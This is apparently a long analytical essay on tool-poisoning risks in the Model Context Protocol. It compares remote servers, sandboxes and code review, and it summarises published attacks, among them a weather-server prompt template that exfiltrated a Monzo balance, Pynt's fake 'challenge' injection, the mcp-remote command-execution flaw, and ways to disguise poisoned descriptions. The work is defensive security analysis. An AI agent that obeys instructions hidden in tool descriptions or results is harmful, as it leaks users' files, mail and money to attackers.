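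### How much authority there is to misuse

The damage from any of these attacks depends on what else the agent can do, and agents can do more each year. Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers in *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute. About 36% were "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing files or sending email. The rest only read or analysed information. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

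If an agent can make payments, a poisoned description might redirect one much as Invariant's redirected an email, though a payment may be harder to reverse. Servers that can make payments are still a small share of the total, but their number is growing fast. Stein found 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

The download figures are a rough guide to use. They cover only the 3,854 servers that Stein could match to two public package registries, and they leave out remote servers, which require no download. They also count installations and treat every tool on an installed server as equally used. The trend is large enough to hold even if the figures are well off, but the actual share of action tools in working agents could be quite different.

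A tool that only reads can be just as useful to a thief. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *When MCP Servers Attack*, surveyed 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers for three abilities that together allow theft: bringing in text from outside, reading private data, and sending data out. An automated analysis flagged 5,666 tools as candidates. The researchers then ran these and confirmed that 1,062 tools, on 370 servers (27.2% of those surveyed), had at least one of these abilities.

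A server can be counted in the 27.2% without being defective, since a tool that reads files is supposed to read files. Only two servers in the survey offered all three abilities on their own, so the danger comes from the combinations that users assemble. When the team built ten such combinations from real tools, nine of them leaked private data at least once in ten attempts. The tenth was meant to send work plans out through a tool that creates folders in a music collection, and the researchers had trouble getting the model to use such unrelated tools together. About 30% of servers needed outside accounts that the team could not easily obtain, so the true number of usable tools may well be higher.

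The team studied instructions that arrive in web pages, posts and emails. An attacker with a poisoned description needs fewer capabilities from the user's tools, because the description already puts the instructions in the model's context and the agent doesn't need a tool that fetches outside text. If the poisoned server is remote, the agent can also send data out in the arguments it passes to that server. The attacker then needs the user's other tools only for access to private data, which the survey found on 155 servers, about 11% of the total. A user who connected five of the surveyed servers at random would have roughly a 45% chance of including at least one of them. People don't choose servers at random, though, and a coding agent such as Cursor can read files before its user has connected any server.

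## When the server runs on someone else's machine

The airlock objection works for an unrestricted local server because the attacker's program already runs under the user's account. With a remote server, the attacker has no program on the user's machine. The host sends requests to a computer that the attacker controls, which sends text back.

### A weather service with no linked accounts

Suppose the user finds a weather service in a directory and gives her host its web address. She installs nothing. Her agent is already connected to the email service she trusts and has a tool that reads files on her laptop.

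The operator of the weather service can use the server's code only to record the arguments of every call the agent makes to the weather tool and to return false forecasts. A typical call contains a place and a date, so a few months of calls would probably show where the user lives and when she travels.

The server's operator may not even learn the user's network address. When a user adds a remote server to Claude, the connection comes from Anthropic's cloud, even in the desktop app, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*. A host that connects directly from her laptop would reveal the address, but the address alone doesn't let anyone open her files.

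The operator can reach much more through the tool's metadata. The weather tool's description can contain instructions to open a file, search the mailbox or summarise the conversation, then put the result in one of the tool's arguments. The operator receives those arguments. The description can also change how the agent uses the email tool, as the calculator's did in Invariant Labs' redirection experiment.

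### The same service with a linked mailbox

Suppose the weather service offers to read her booking confirmations and send forecasts for her destinations. She signs in to her mail provider, which lists the permissions, or scopes, the service wants. She approves read access, and the mail provider issues the service a token.

The operator's code can now read her mailbox without the agent, even while her laptop is off, and no tool call appears in the host's log. Her mail provider may record the access, but the record would show a service she had authorised. In *Old Security Rakes In New MCP Yards*, Delimarsky warns that a remote server might summarise someone's email as promised and also copy all of it elsewhere.

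A poisoned description could still make the agent collect the same mail through the email tool. But the model might refuse, and the calls would be visible to the user if she looked. For reading this mailbox, poisoning now adds almost nothing. The other goals change less:

| Attacker's goal | No linked account | Mailbox linked with read access |
|---|---|---|
| Record the places and dates she asks about | Code is enough | Code is enough |
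| Read her old mail | Metadata only | Both, and the code is surer |
| Send mail in her name | Metadata only | Metadata only |
| Read files on her laptop | Metadata only | Metadata only |
| Learn what she has told the agent | Metadata only | Metadata only |

The third row depends on the scope. If she also grants permission to send, the operator's code can send mail itself. A scope can allow more than a service's tools do. OpenAI's developer guide lists six read-only tools for its older Gmail connector, but five of them use the gmail.modify scope, which also allows changes to the mailbox. A malicious service with that scope could change the mailbox even if it had no tools for doing so.

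The table also assumes that she links the mailbox the agent uses. If she links her personal account but the agent uses her office account, the office mail stays in the "metadata only" column.

If she only removes the weather service from her host, its operator may still hold a working token for her mail account. According to Anthropic's help page, users can revoke permissions in Claude's settings or in the outside service's security settings. Her mail account's settings are the surer place, since the mail provider issued this token to the weather service.

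### Requests that give away too much

A remote operator can misuse any data the agent has good reason to send. A weather tool needs little data, but a translation service receives whole documents, and its operator can keep them without any tool poisoning. The harm a remote server can do through its code alone therefore depends a good deal on what its tool is for.

It also depends on how the model writes its requests. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations* warns that any server may receive sensitive data in ordinary queries, because ChatGPT may include something the user told it earlier. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* makes a similar point about agents that search several sources for one report, since they may use what they find in one source to write a query for another. The author set up a small remote server to test this. An operator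 who only answers searches and keeps the queries could collect private information this way, but only what the model happens to include.

A dishonest operator can improve these odds by requesting more data. OpenAI describes a flight-booking server whose schedule lookup has parameters for a summary of the conversation and the user's annual income and home address. Like the restaurant-booking tool that asks for medical details, this request belongs to the metadata path, since the server's code only receives what the model fills in. OpenAI adds that trusting the developer may not solve the problem, because a developer may sincerely think it reasonable to request data the user would rather not share.

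Confirmation prompts often miss these leaks. According to OpenAI's guide, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before "write" actions, which change something, but a weather lookup is a "read". A malicious operator can log the lookup's arguments, so a read can send data out as effectively as an email. OpenAI names this risk and considers it minimal if the user trusts the developer to label actions correctly and not to steal data. Anthropic's help page notes that in Research, Claude can call tools from connected servers without further approval. It advises users to turn off tools that can write, but that would not stop a leak through a weather lookup.

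OpenAI's developer interface is stricter. By default it requests approval before any data goes to a remote server, though developers can switch this off.

Even an honest operator may lose control of the server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) searched public sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 working remote servers, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some could let an outsider query the database behind a server or reach the provider's internal systems. Someone who fully took over the weather service this way could read incoming requests, use any stored mail tokens and rewrite the tool's description.

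Many of Padilla's servers may have had few users. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third of four scans, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived projects. Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth sign-in. That is a serious fault in a server that holds private data, but it may not matter much for one that publishes forecasts.

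### How a sign-in page let a remote server run commands

The comparison so far assumes that the user's own software works properly. In July 2025 the software security company JFrog disclosed a flaw that let a remote server run commands on the user's machine.

The flaw was in mcp-remote, a small program that relays messages between a host and a remote server. Many hosts at the time could connect only to local servers, so their users ran mcp-remote as a local server and gave it the remote server's address.

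JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) traces the problem to the sign-in step. When a remote server requires a sign-in, it sends the client the address of the login page, and the client opens it in a browser. mcp-remote passed this address to the function that opens the browser without checking that it was an ordinary web address. On Windows, the function put the address into a system command, so a specially written address could make the machine run whatever the attacker chose. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had limited control over what they did.

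CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, scored 9.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Version 0.1.16 fixed it. An attacker could exploit it by running a malicious server, taking over a legitimate one, or intercepting an unencrypted connection from the same local network.

The sign-in happens before the host receives the server's list of tools, so the model played no part in the attack. Anyone who connected to a malicious weather service through an affected version on Windows had, in effect, installed a malicious local server. The operator's code could then do anything an unrestricted program can, so a poisoned description would have added little.

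Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports similar flaws in Google's Gemini CLI, VS Code, Windsurf and several other clients. The company disclosed them between June and August 2025. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) describes the same kind of attack on Claude Code. Anthropic fixed Claude Code and also changed the TypeScript software development kit for MCP to reject dangerous types of address, which protected other clients that use the kit.

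These flaws let a stranger's server on another machine gain access to the user's machine, so Anthropic had a good reason to change the SDK. It declined to change the SDK when OX Security complained about launch commands, and the airlock principle supports both decisions.

Veria Labs could not run its code through the ChatGPT and Claude web apps. A policy on ChatGPT's web page blocks such scripts, and Claude's web app handled the address on Anthropic's servers, where the script had no effect.

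Until it is patched, such a flaw is far more useful to an attacker than a poisoned description. But updates fix these flaws, and hosts that connect directly to remote servers no longer need mcp-remote. A poisoned description doesn't depend on a bug in the client, so no update to mcp-remote would have stopped it.

Obsidian Security notes that a remote server's main way to compromise the user's machine is normally indirect prompt injection. This requires a chain of other tools and some knowledge of the user's system, which Obsidian calls "usually very difficult to achieve". That seems right for taking over a computer, but stealing one file or redirecting one email is much easier, since the agent may already have a tool that does it.

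### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users

Both companies warn users about remote servers that they add themselves, and treat the server's text as part of the danger. OpenAI writes in its developer guide that a malicious server "can exfiltrate sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context", which is far more than the server's own code could reach. OpenAI also calls the mode that gives ChatGPT full MCP access "powerful but dangerous".

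Its guide to building servers has a table of six risky scenarios, with a column on whether trusting the server's developer makes each one safe. Trust largely removes the risk in only one of them, the leak through a read action. In the others, the attacker's instructions can arrive through a different server, or through data that an honest server passes on. Even if every developer were trustworthy and none poisoned their tools, someone else could still send the user a malicious email.

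According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, users must tick a box under a risk warning for each custom server. In company workspaces, only administrators and owners can publish a connection for others to use, and ChatGPT keeps a fixed copy of the approved tools, which guards against later changes to their descriptions.

Anthropic's help page warns that malicious servers may include hidden instructions to make Claude do things the user didn't intend. Claude has protections that "attempt to block these attacks", but Anthropic still tells users to connect only to servers they trust and to watch each tool's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Connector verification* labels remote connections as "verified", "community" or "custom", but the label doesn't change what a server can do. Anthropic has reviewed "verified" connections for quality and security, "community" ones have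 passed automated checks, and "custom" ones have had no review.

Both companies also advise users to limit the permissions they grant. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports Microsoft's similar warning against giving a service full access to a mailbox when read access would do. This advice is sensible, but it limits only the code path. If a user refuses to link her mailbox to a weather service, the weather service's description can still direct the agent to the email service she linked separately, and the weather service's permission screen has no setting to prevent this.

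Notion makes workspace software with a built-in agent. Its *Security best practices for Agent connections* warns that a malicious server could hide a request for recent messages or secret data in its tool descriptions.

Anthropic's guide to adding connections lists prompt injection among the risks of a server added by web address. For extensions that run on the user's computer, it says instead that they have the user's permissions and send no data unless someone designed them to. That offers little reassurance if the designer is malicious. A local extension's description can also contain hidden instructions, but its code is usually the bigger worry, which is consistent with the guide's difference in emphasis.

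### What the July 2026 revision changed

The revision of 28 July 2026 changed remote connections more than any earlier version. Its main security changes concern sign-in, which MCP did not cover when it launched. According to Dhamsania, MCP gained an authorization framework in March 2025. In June 2025 it added a rule meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens intended for other services.

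Model Context Protocol (2026) describes two further protections in its announcement. A client must now check which login server sent a response before it uses the sign-in code inside, and it must keep each login server's credentials separate. Without these protections, a client can hand one service's sign-in code to another. Model Context Protocol (2026), in its post on the release candidate, notes that this mix-up is more prevalent in MCP because one client talks to many servers. Without these protections, the weather service's operator could have tried to get into the user's email account through the client, without involving the model.

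The protection is incomplete for now. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that login servers "should" identify themselves in the response, and clients are required to check the identity only if it is there. Under a future version, clients will be expected to reject responses without an identity.

The revision also prevents a server from asking the user a question unless it is handling a call from her client. The project has deprecated sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. One sampling option lets the server request context from all the connected servers, though the host can refuse. This gives a remote operator a possible route through the host to other servers' data. Sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, so the route is still open.

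Two other changes may give attackers new openings. Remote servers used to track a conversation with a session number in the message headers, which the model didn't see, but the revision removed it. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, can now give the model an identifier to pass back in later calls. The project argues that this often works better, because the model can pass identifiers between tools. Kale objects that anyone who can read or plant such an identifier through prompt injection may be able to use it as a credential. The weather tool's description could lead the agent to send the shopping service's identifier to the weather service. This would help the weather service's operator only if the shopping service accepted the identifier without checking who sent it.

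The revision also includes MCP Apps, an official extension that lets a server supply an interactive web page for the host to display inside the conversation. A remote operator can therefore run some code on the user's machine, although the host confines it to a sandboxed frame and applies the usual approval steps to any action it starts. Kale warns that an attacker could plant a malicious script in such a page, but accepts that the sandbox limits the damage.

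Nothing in the announcement restricts what a server's author can write in a tool description. The new version makes it harder for a remote operator to obtain other services' credentials through the client, but leaves the metadata path largely unchanged.

### Does the objection apply when nothing is installed?

The user of the weather service has avoided installing untrusted software, as the objection advises. If she compares the service to anything, it will probably be a website. People open strangers' websites every day, and a browser normally prevents one site from reading the mail open in another tab. An MCP host doesn't separate servers this way once their text reaches the model, so the habits she learned from the web would lead her to underestimate the risk.

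Delimarsky's version of the objection does cover remote servers. He advises users to check who built a service, read its scopes and grant as little as possible. This is the right advice for the linked mailbox, where tool poisoning adds little to the danger he describes. The weather service has no linked account, so there are no scopes to read. Only checking who built it would help, and with a remote server that mostly means judging the operator, because the user can't inspect the running code.

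A list of risks gives only limited support to the objection that conventional security matters more for remote servers. Dhamsania cites a comparison of the NSA's guidance with a list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Only two of the ten concern text that an agent reads and acts on, and the other eight concern things like credentials and permissions. But the count doesn't show how much damage each risk does. Many of the eight are also faults in honest servers that an outsider could exploit, whereas the objection is about what a malicious server's own author can do.

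The objection that tool poisoning adds no risk beyond installing untrusted code mostly fails when the server is remote, the client has no open flaw and the user has linked no accounts. It becomes stronger with each account she links. If she connects her mail, calendar and documents to a single remote assistant, its operator can already read most of what a poisoned description could collect. Poisoning then matters mainly for her local files, her conversations and the accounts she linked elsewhere.

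## When the server runs in a sandbox

A remote server's code can do little because it runs on a different machine from the user's files. A sandbox can limit a local server in much the same way. The calculator still runs on her laptop, but the operating system blocks it from opening her documents or connecting to the internet. Its tool descriptions still go to the model.

### What a sandbox takes away from a server

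A container gives a program its own file system, which holds only the files copied into it or mounted in it. A WebAssembly plug-in runs in a small virtual machine and cannot open a file or a network connection unless the program running it provides a way. An operating-system sandbox runs the program in place, and the system refuses certain requests from it. macOS includes one called Seatbelt, and Linux users often use bubblewrap. To isolate each tool an agent can run, the NSA recommends sandboxes of this kind, including AppContainers on Windows and AppArmor or SELinux on Linux.

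How well these sandboxes protect the user depends on their settings. A container with Docker's default settings, for example, can connect to the whole internet. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a stricter sandbox, where the server can write only to named folders, connect only to approved addresses, and use limited memory and processing. The server inherits no credentials or environment variables from the user's machine, so it does not receive the tokens that many developers keep there. A server that works with GitHub still needs a GitHub token, though, and malicious code can misuse any credential the user gives it.

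Users can also undo the sandbox's protection by accident. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns against connecting Docker's control socket to a server's container, because the server could then start a new container with access to the user's whole disk.

Servers can still work under strict settings. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use real tools, runs 36 production servers in containers with mostly read-only files and lets each server connect only to the outside services it needs. The benchmark's developers had good reason to work out those rules for every server, but a user who adds a weather tool in a minute probably won't do the same.

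The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. Its *Security Best Practices* (2025) says clients "SHOULD" launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and let users grant more as needed. The only firm requirement in that passage is that clients offering one-click installation of local servers show the exact command and get the user's consent first.

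### Why the description still reaches the model

A sandbox controls what a program can do through the operating system. It can stop the calculator from opening a key file to steal the key, but it has to let the calculator write to standard output, because every local server needs that to be useful. The calculator sends its list of tools through that same channel, and a poisoned list differs from a harmless one only in what its sentences mean.

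If the agent follows a poisoned description, the host or another server carries out the harmful action, and the sandbox's restrictions on the calculator's process don't apply to either.

Filtering the text requires separate software that intercepts and reads the messages between the agent and its servers. According to the NSA, security proxies that can parse MCP messages are limited and still maturing. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that none of the hosts it tested verified tool descriptions, so the success of an attack depended mainly on the model.

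### A weather server that reads a bank balance

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) set out to show how little skill it takes to attack a connected agent. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server in MCP's official documentation. One addition was a tool that posts whatever it receives to webhook.site, a free service that displays incoming data and requires no account. The other was a prompt template, a ready-made request that a server offers and the user chooses to run.

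The template was for personalised weather advice. Its steps included checking the user's bank balance, supposedly to decide whether to suggest a taxi or public transport, and then sending the data off, supposedly to improve the service.

The researchers connected Claude Desktop to this server and to a separate server with access to one author's account at the British bank Monzo. When he ran the weather template, Claude found the bank server's balance tool, called it, and passed the result to the weather server's tool along with his location and the time. A balance of £1,469.36 appeared on the webhook.site page. The whole set-up took less than two hours.

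Claude Desktop asked for approval before every tool call, including the one that sent the balance out. Croce and South assumed that a typical user would accept these requests because they looked like part of the weather advice, but the only user in the test was a researcher who knew about the attack. The experiment therefore shows that the agent would carry out the theft, but not how many users would approve it. Croce and South concede that a careful user might ask why a weather service needs to send data to an outside address. The attack also requires that the victim has already connected a bank, and Monzo's authorisation lapsed after 30 hours.

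The malicious instructions were in the prompt template, so this wasn't strictly tool poisoning. The model read them only because the user chose the template. A template's text usually enters the conversation as if the user had typed it. A tool description reaches the model without the user choosing it, though a model may give it less weight than a request that seems to come from the user.

An attacker would still have a reason to move the instructions from a template into a tool description. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that every client supports tools, while some, such as Cursor at the time, did not support templates. Invariant Labs' experiments suggest that this could work, but Croce and South did not try it.

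### The same theft in four settings

Suppose the attacker puts the instructions in the forecast tool's description. The user runs the weather server on her laptop, and her agent is also connected to the bank server, which keeps its normal access throughout. The table shows how the attacker could get her balance.

| Limits on the weather server | Code path to the balance | Metadata path to the balance | Exit |
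|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open, if the code can find the bank token | Open | The weather server's own code |
| No file access | Closed | Open | The weather server's own code |
| No file or network access, and the agent has no other tool that sends data out | Closed | Open, but the balance gets no further than the weather server | None |
| No file or network access, but the agent has an email or web tool | Closed | Open | The agent's email or web tool |

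Without a sandbox, the attacker would do better to use code, which has a good chance of finding the bank server's token on the laptop. The code could then request the balance directly from the bank, without the approval prompts that the published attack produced.

A sandbox that blocks only file access would not have affected the published attack, because the added tool never opened a file. It received the balance from the agent and made one web request. In this sandbox, the server's code can no longer find the token itself, so the attacker would use poisoning to get it. There may be another way if the server can still connect to other programs on the same laptop, such as one that accepts requests without authentication, as the WhatsApp bridge once did.

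Blocking the network as well stops the theft if the agent has no other way to send data out. The agent might still pass the balance to the weather tool, but the weather server can't forward it. In the Hacker News thread *Poison everywhere*, the commenter tuananh makes this argument about a tool server he wrote, which runs WebAssembly plug-ins with no file or network access unless the user allows it. He says that plug-ins that tried to steal SSH keys could not send them out.

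The argument is sound for a fully isolated server. Full isolation suits a calculator, but a weather server needs a network connection to fetch a forecast. The user has to allow at least one address, and if the attacker runs the weather service there, data can leave the sandbox and reach the attacker. An honest but widely used platform can be a problem too, because the attacker may have an account on it.

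The attacker needs a way to send data out only if the goal is to steal data. If the bank server can make payments, a tool description from the weather server might get the agent to send money to the attacker, even if the weather server cannot send any data out.

The last setting is probably the most realistic, since many people want an agent that can send email or look things up on the web. The poisoned description can include an instruction to email the balance to the attacker, or to open a web address that contains the balance. The weather server never receives the balance, so its lack of a network connection doesn't prevent the leak. The user is most likely to notice at the approval prompt for the email, if the host shows one and displays the recipient clearly.

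If a sandbox blocks the network but lets the weather server read files, the server's code and tool description could also work together to leak a private key that neither could leak alone. The code could read the key but not send it, while the agent could send an email but might have no tool that opens files. The key gets out if the code puts it in the forecast and the description leads the agent to forward the forecast by email.

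### How far a sandbox helps

A sandboxed server poses no theft risk in the third setting, but it can still do harm in the others, contrary to what some people conclude from arguments like tuananh's. *Demystifying MCP (Model Context Protocol)*, from the security company Pynt, argues that the risk from an agent is the combined capability of all its servers, sandboxed or not.

Pynt's demonstration used two servers connected to Claude Desktop, one of them malicious. When the user asked for the latest technology news, the malicious server replied that the agent first had to solve a challenge. The challenge required the user's latest transactions, so the agent fetched them from the other server and submitted them to the malicious one as its answer. These instructions arrived in a tool result, so the agent had to call the tool first. The malicious server didn't need access to anything on the laptop,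 so a sandbox that blocked only its access to files would not have stopped the attack.

A sandbox can make this kind of theft easier if the host relaxes its other checks in return. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, VS Code automatically approves tool confirmations for a server when its sandbox is turned on, because the server runs in a controlled environment. VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* presents this as a benefit because the agent can work without prompting the user at every step.

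That trade makes sense for the code path, since the sandbox limits what an approved call can make the server do, but less sense for the metadata path, where the harm comes from what the agent puts in the arguments. In the Monzo experiment, the last approval prompt was the user's final chance to keep her balance from reaching the attacker. With VS Code's sandbox on, she would probably never see that prompt. The theft would then fail only if the sandbox's list of allowed web domains left out the attacker's.

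Sandboxing is still useful, because a tight sandbox would block most of what unrestricted code can do on the laptop, including the most reliable attacks. Invariant Labs was right that a sandbox would not have stopped its WhatsApp attack. The remaining attacks work only while the agent is running and depend on the model following the attacker's instructions.

Sandboxes also limit what an attacker can do with honest servers. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for tools that reach files beyond their stated purpose when an attacker influences their arguments. Anthropic's server for Git, the version-control system, had such a flaw. Its tool for adding files to the next saved version of a project also accepted files from outside the project. An agent could add a credentials file this way and then ask for a list of changes, which included the file's contents.

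The researchers tested each suspected flaw in three runs. First they carried out the attack with no sandbox and checked that the server's response contained a planted credential. Then they made an ordinary request inside a sandbox to confirm that the tool still worked. Finally they repeated the attack inside the sandbox and checked that the credential stayed out of the response. They confirmed 150 flaws, counting only those that passed all three runs. The study therefore can't show how often sandboxes fail, but it does show that a narrow sandbox can block attacks on many real flaws without breaking the tool.

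A poisoned description from the weather server could supply the harmful arguments for the Git tool. A sandbox around the Git server would prevent this because that server opens the file, but a sandbox around the weather server would not. For the metadata path, then, it is more useful to confine the trusted servers that an attacker would want to misuse than the server with the poisoned description. However, a sandbox can't prevent misuse of the actions a tool needs to do its job. An email server has to be able to send email, and a sandbox can't check whether the user chose the recipient.

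The same study suggests that many servers have more file access than their purpose implies. Of 4,806 servers it sorted by function, 787 (16.4%) could work with files even though file handling was not their main job. The researchers treat this only as a rough signal, since a server that keeps information between sessions has a good reason to store it on disk.

Tool poisoning adds more risk to a sandboxed server than to an unrestricted one, because the sandbox stops the server's code from achieving some of an attacker's goals that poisoned metadata can still achieve. The sandbox still reduces the total danger from the server, so a user is safer with it.

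### When the agent is confined too

A user can also confine the whole agent instead of a single server. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes several ways to do this for Claude Code, including containers, virtual machines and the sandbox runtime, which Anthropic still labels a beta research preview. Each puts the agent, its file tools and its local tool servers behind the same boundary.

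A malicious calculator inside the sandbox can read the project files and probably the conversation, and a poisoned description can get the agent to read them too. The sandbox limits both attacks, so the comparison is much the same as on an unrestricted laptop, except that there is less to steal. Poisoning still adds risk if the agent has accounts whose credentials are outside the sandbox, such as a mailbox connected through a vendor's cloud.

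The agent's sandbox also has to allow at least one outgoing connection, because Claude Code must reach Anthropic or another model provider to work. Most projects need access to other addresses too. Anthropic warns that any approach that allows outgoing connections "can still leak data the agent can read", and that a sandboxed session may be able to edit files that Claude Code loads as configuration. If so, malicious code or a misled agent could add a new tool server to those files, and that server would run unsandboxed the next time the user launched Claude Code outside the sandbox.

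Other products confine the agent but not its servers. Docker's *MCP gateway* connects an agent inside a Docker sandbox to tool servers that the user registers on her own machine. Local servers run on that machine, outside the sandbox, and Docker warns that they can access its files, its network and any credentials made available to them. This setup keeps sign-in tokens for remote services out of the agent's sandbox, but a malicious local server can reach far more than the agent can. The objection to tool poisoning therefore applies almost in full, because the user has installed an untrusted program that the agent's sandbox does not confine.

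A sandboxed agent can also use benign servers outside the sandbox, so its access includes everything those servers let it do. If one of them can read files on the laptop, a poisoned description could get the agent to request a file that it could not open itself.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands that Claude runs, not the file tools or local tool servers, according to Anthropic. It would probably stop the Trail of Bits attack that loosened permissions on the user's home directory, because by default a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder and a temporary one. Claude may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, but in the ordinary manual mode the user sees a prompt that labels it unsandboxed.

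The built-in sandbox would do much less against Invariant Labs' adding tool. Denying access to the user's keys in the sandbox's own settings stops shell commands from reading them, but not Claude's separate file-reading tool. Denying access in Claude Code's permission rules covers both, because Claude Code also uses those rules when it sets up the sandbox.

### What hosts do by default

Most local servers probably run with no sandbox unless the user sets one up. VS Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it for a particular server, and it works only on macOS and Linux. Its settings let the user list files that a server may not read, so a server can apparently read any file she forgets to list. VS Code also supports a second, portable configuration format that has no sandbox setting for individual servers.

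Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is also off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands unsandboxed unless she has changed another setting. Local tool servers run with her full access whether or not this sandbox is on, though she can confine a server separately with the sandbox runtime.

Sandboxes that are on by default or easy to enable often leave the network open. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, the sandbox in the GitHub Copilot app allows internet and local network connections until the user restricts them. In the sandbox of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, tool servers need open internet access to work, and Kiro's documentation lists prompt injection and the theft of code and secrets among the risks of granting it. In both cases, an agent that reads a poisoned tool description may be able to send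 data out without leaving the sandbox.

There seems to be no published count of how many tool servers run in sandboxes. The nearest figure comes from *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026), a survey by Stacklok, which sells a platform for running MCP servers securely. Of the 300 senior technical leaders at large companies surveyed in December 2025, 47% reported network isolation for their MCP servers. Network isolation may only mean that a server is on a private company network, and 29% of the respondents' organisations were still planning or evaluating their use of MCP.

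The share is probably lower among individual developers, who have no security team to set rules for them. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* found live connections to tool servers in just over half of the nearly 10,000 developer environments it covered. Snyk, which sells security software for developers, says these servers are installed directly on developers' machines, outside existing security controls.

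## When the server's code has been reviewed

A company that doesn't sandbox its tool servers may instead review their code before staff install them. A reviewer who opens the calculator's source might find one function that adds two numbers. The code of Invariant Labs' poisoned adding tool would have looked much the same, since only the tool's description was harmful. If a review would catch malicious code but miss a poisoned description, poisoning adds risk even on an unrestricted laptop, where malicious server code could steal the same files.

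### What a code review checks

Human reviewers mostly look for operations that a program doesn't need. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to pick out malicious tool servers, and 14 relied mainly on reading the source code. They looked for file operations, communication with outside addresses, and code deliberately made hard to follow (obfuscation), none of which appear in the adding function.

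Code analysers automatically search for known dangerous patterns, such as outside text that ends up in a system command. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran such analysers on 222 open-source Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). They did not study the effects of prompt injection on the model, so a clean result gives no information about a server's tool descriptions. Because the analysers flag most servers, a flag also does little to distinguish malicious servers from careless ones.

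A package scanner checks a package and its dependencies against lists of releases known to be vulnerable or malicious. A malware detector compares files with samples of known malware and monitors running programs for suspicious behaviour, such as a new program that opens a private key and then contacts an unfamiliar address. A newly written calculator with a poisoned description is not on those lists, and its process neither opens the key nor contacts an unfamiliar address. The agent opens the key, which may not look suspicious because coding agents open files routinely.

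In Python, a tool's description is often the function's docstring, a note at the top of the function that explains its purpose. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Python software kit for MCP can turn docstrings into tool descriptions automatically. Docstrings rarely affect what an ordinary program does, so code analysers have little reason to examine them. In a tool server, however, the host passes the docstring to a model that may act on it.

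### Is a paragraph easier to find than a line of code?

A human reviewer, though, can read the docstring in plain English a few lines above the function's code. Someone who knows about tool poisoning can read a small server's descriptions in minutes, and doesn't need to be a programmer to find it suspicious that a calculator's description mentions a private key. Malicious code can be much harder to spot. It may be in a dependency of a dependency, which hardly anyone reads, or in a single tool hidden among many good ones, a tactic Zhao and colleagues warn about.

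Automated code checks can also miss vulnerabilities. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of its analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Without running the servers, the analyser flagged both Python ones but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it could not properly parse JavaScript. The researchers detected all seven when they ran the servers in a sandbox.

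Song and colleagues wrote a weather server with two functions whose names differ by one letter, and hid the supposedly malicious one far down the file, behind blank lines. Three directories of tool servers (Smithery, MCP.so and Glama) listed it, and Glama labelled it safe to use. This is weak evidence about code scanning, because the function did nothing harmful and a scanner had nothing to detect. But all three directories listed the server even though its documentation described it as a simulated attack.

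Attackers can also disguise descriptions. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) lists zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and letters from other alphabets that look like English ones. A short program can find both, but plausible sentences are harder to judge. The spellchecker that Trail of Bits described was presented as a compliance requirement, which a reviewer at a bank might well believe. A server can also assemble its descriptions when it runs, so the reviewer needs to read the tool list that the host receives as well as the source.

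Software can help check tool descriptions for poisoning. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 48 poisoned descriptions and 94 harmless ones. Pattern-matching rules from Cisco's scanner for tool servers caught 10 of the poisoned descriptions and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones. Three language classifiers trained for the study on similar examples made no mistakes. In one of them, words such as "must", "should" and "will" counted strongly towards a verdict of poisoning, while "delete" and "execute" were not among the most influential. This makes sense, since poisoned descriptions usually give orders instead of describing the tool, as documentation usually does.

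The perfect score probably overstates how well these classifiers would do in practice. All the poisoned examples came from a single benchmark and the harmless ones from popular public servers, so a classifier could succeed partly by recognising the benchmark's style. Mattsson and colleagues accept that the classifiers would struggle with an attack that looked very different. They also tested only English, and their tool doesn't examine code. Still, the results suggest that poisoned descriptions are easy to catch if someone checks them and the attacker hasn't tried to evade detection.

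An attacker who expects a code review gains a good deal by putting harmful instructions in a tool's description instead of the code, but loses most of that advantage if the reviewer also reads the descriptions. Users have less opportunity to read them. Huang and colleagues note that Cline and Claude Code show tool descriptions on their configuration pages during set-up, but that users typically don't see the full text once the agent is working.

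### Descriptions that don't match the code

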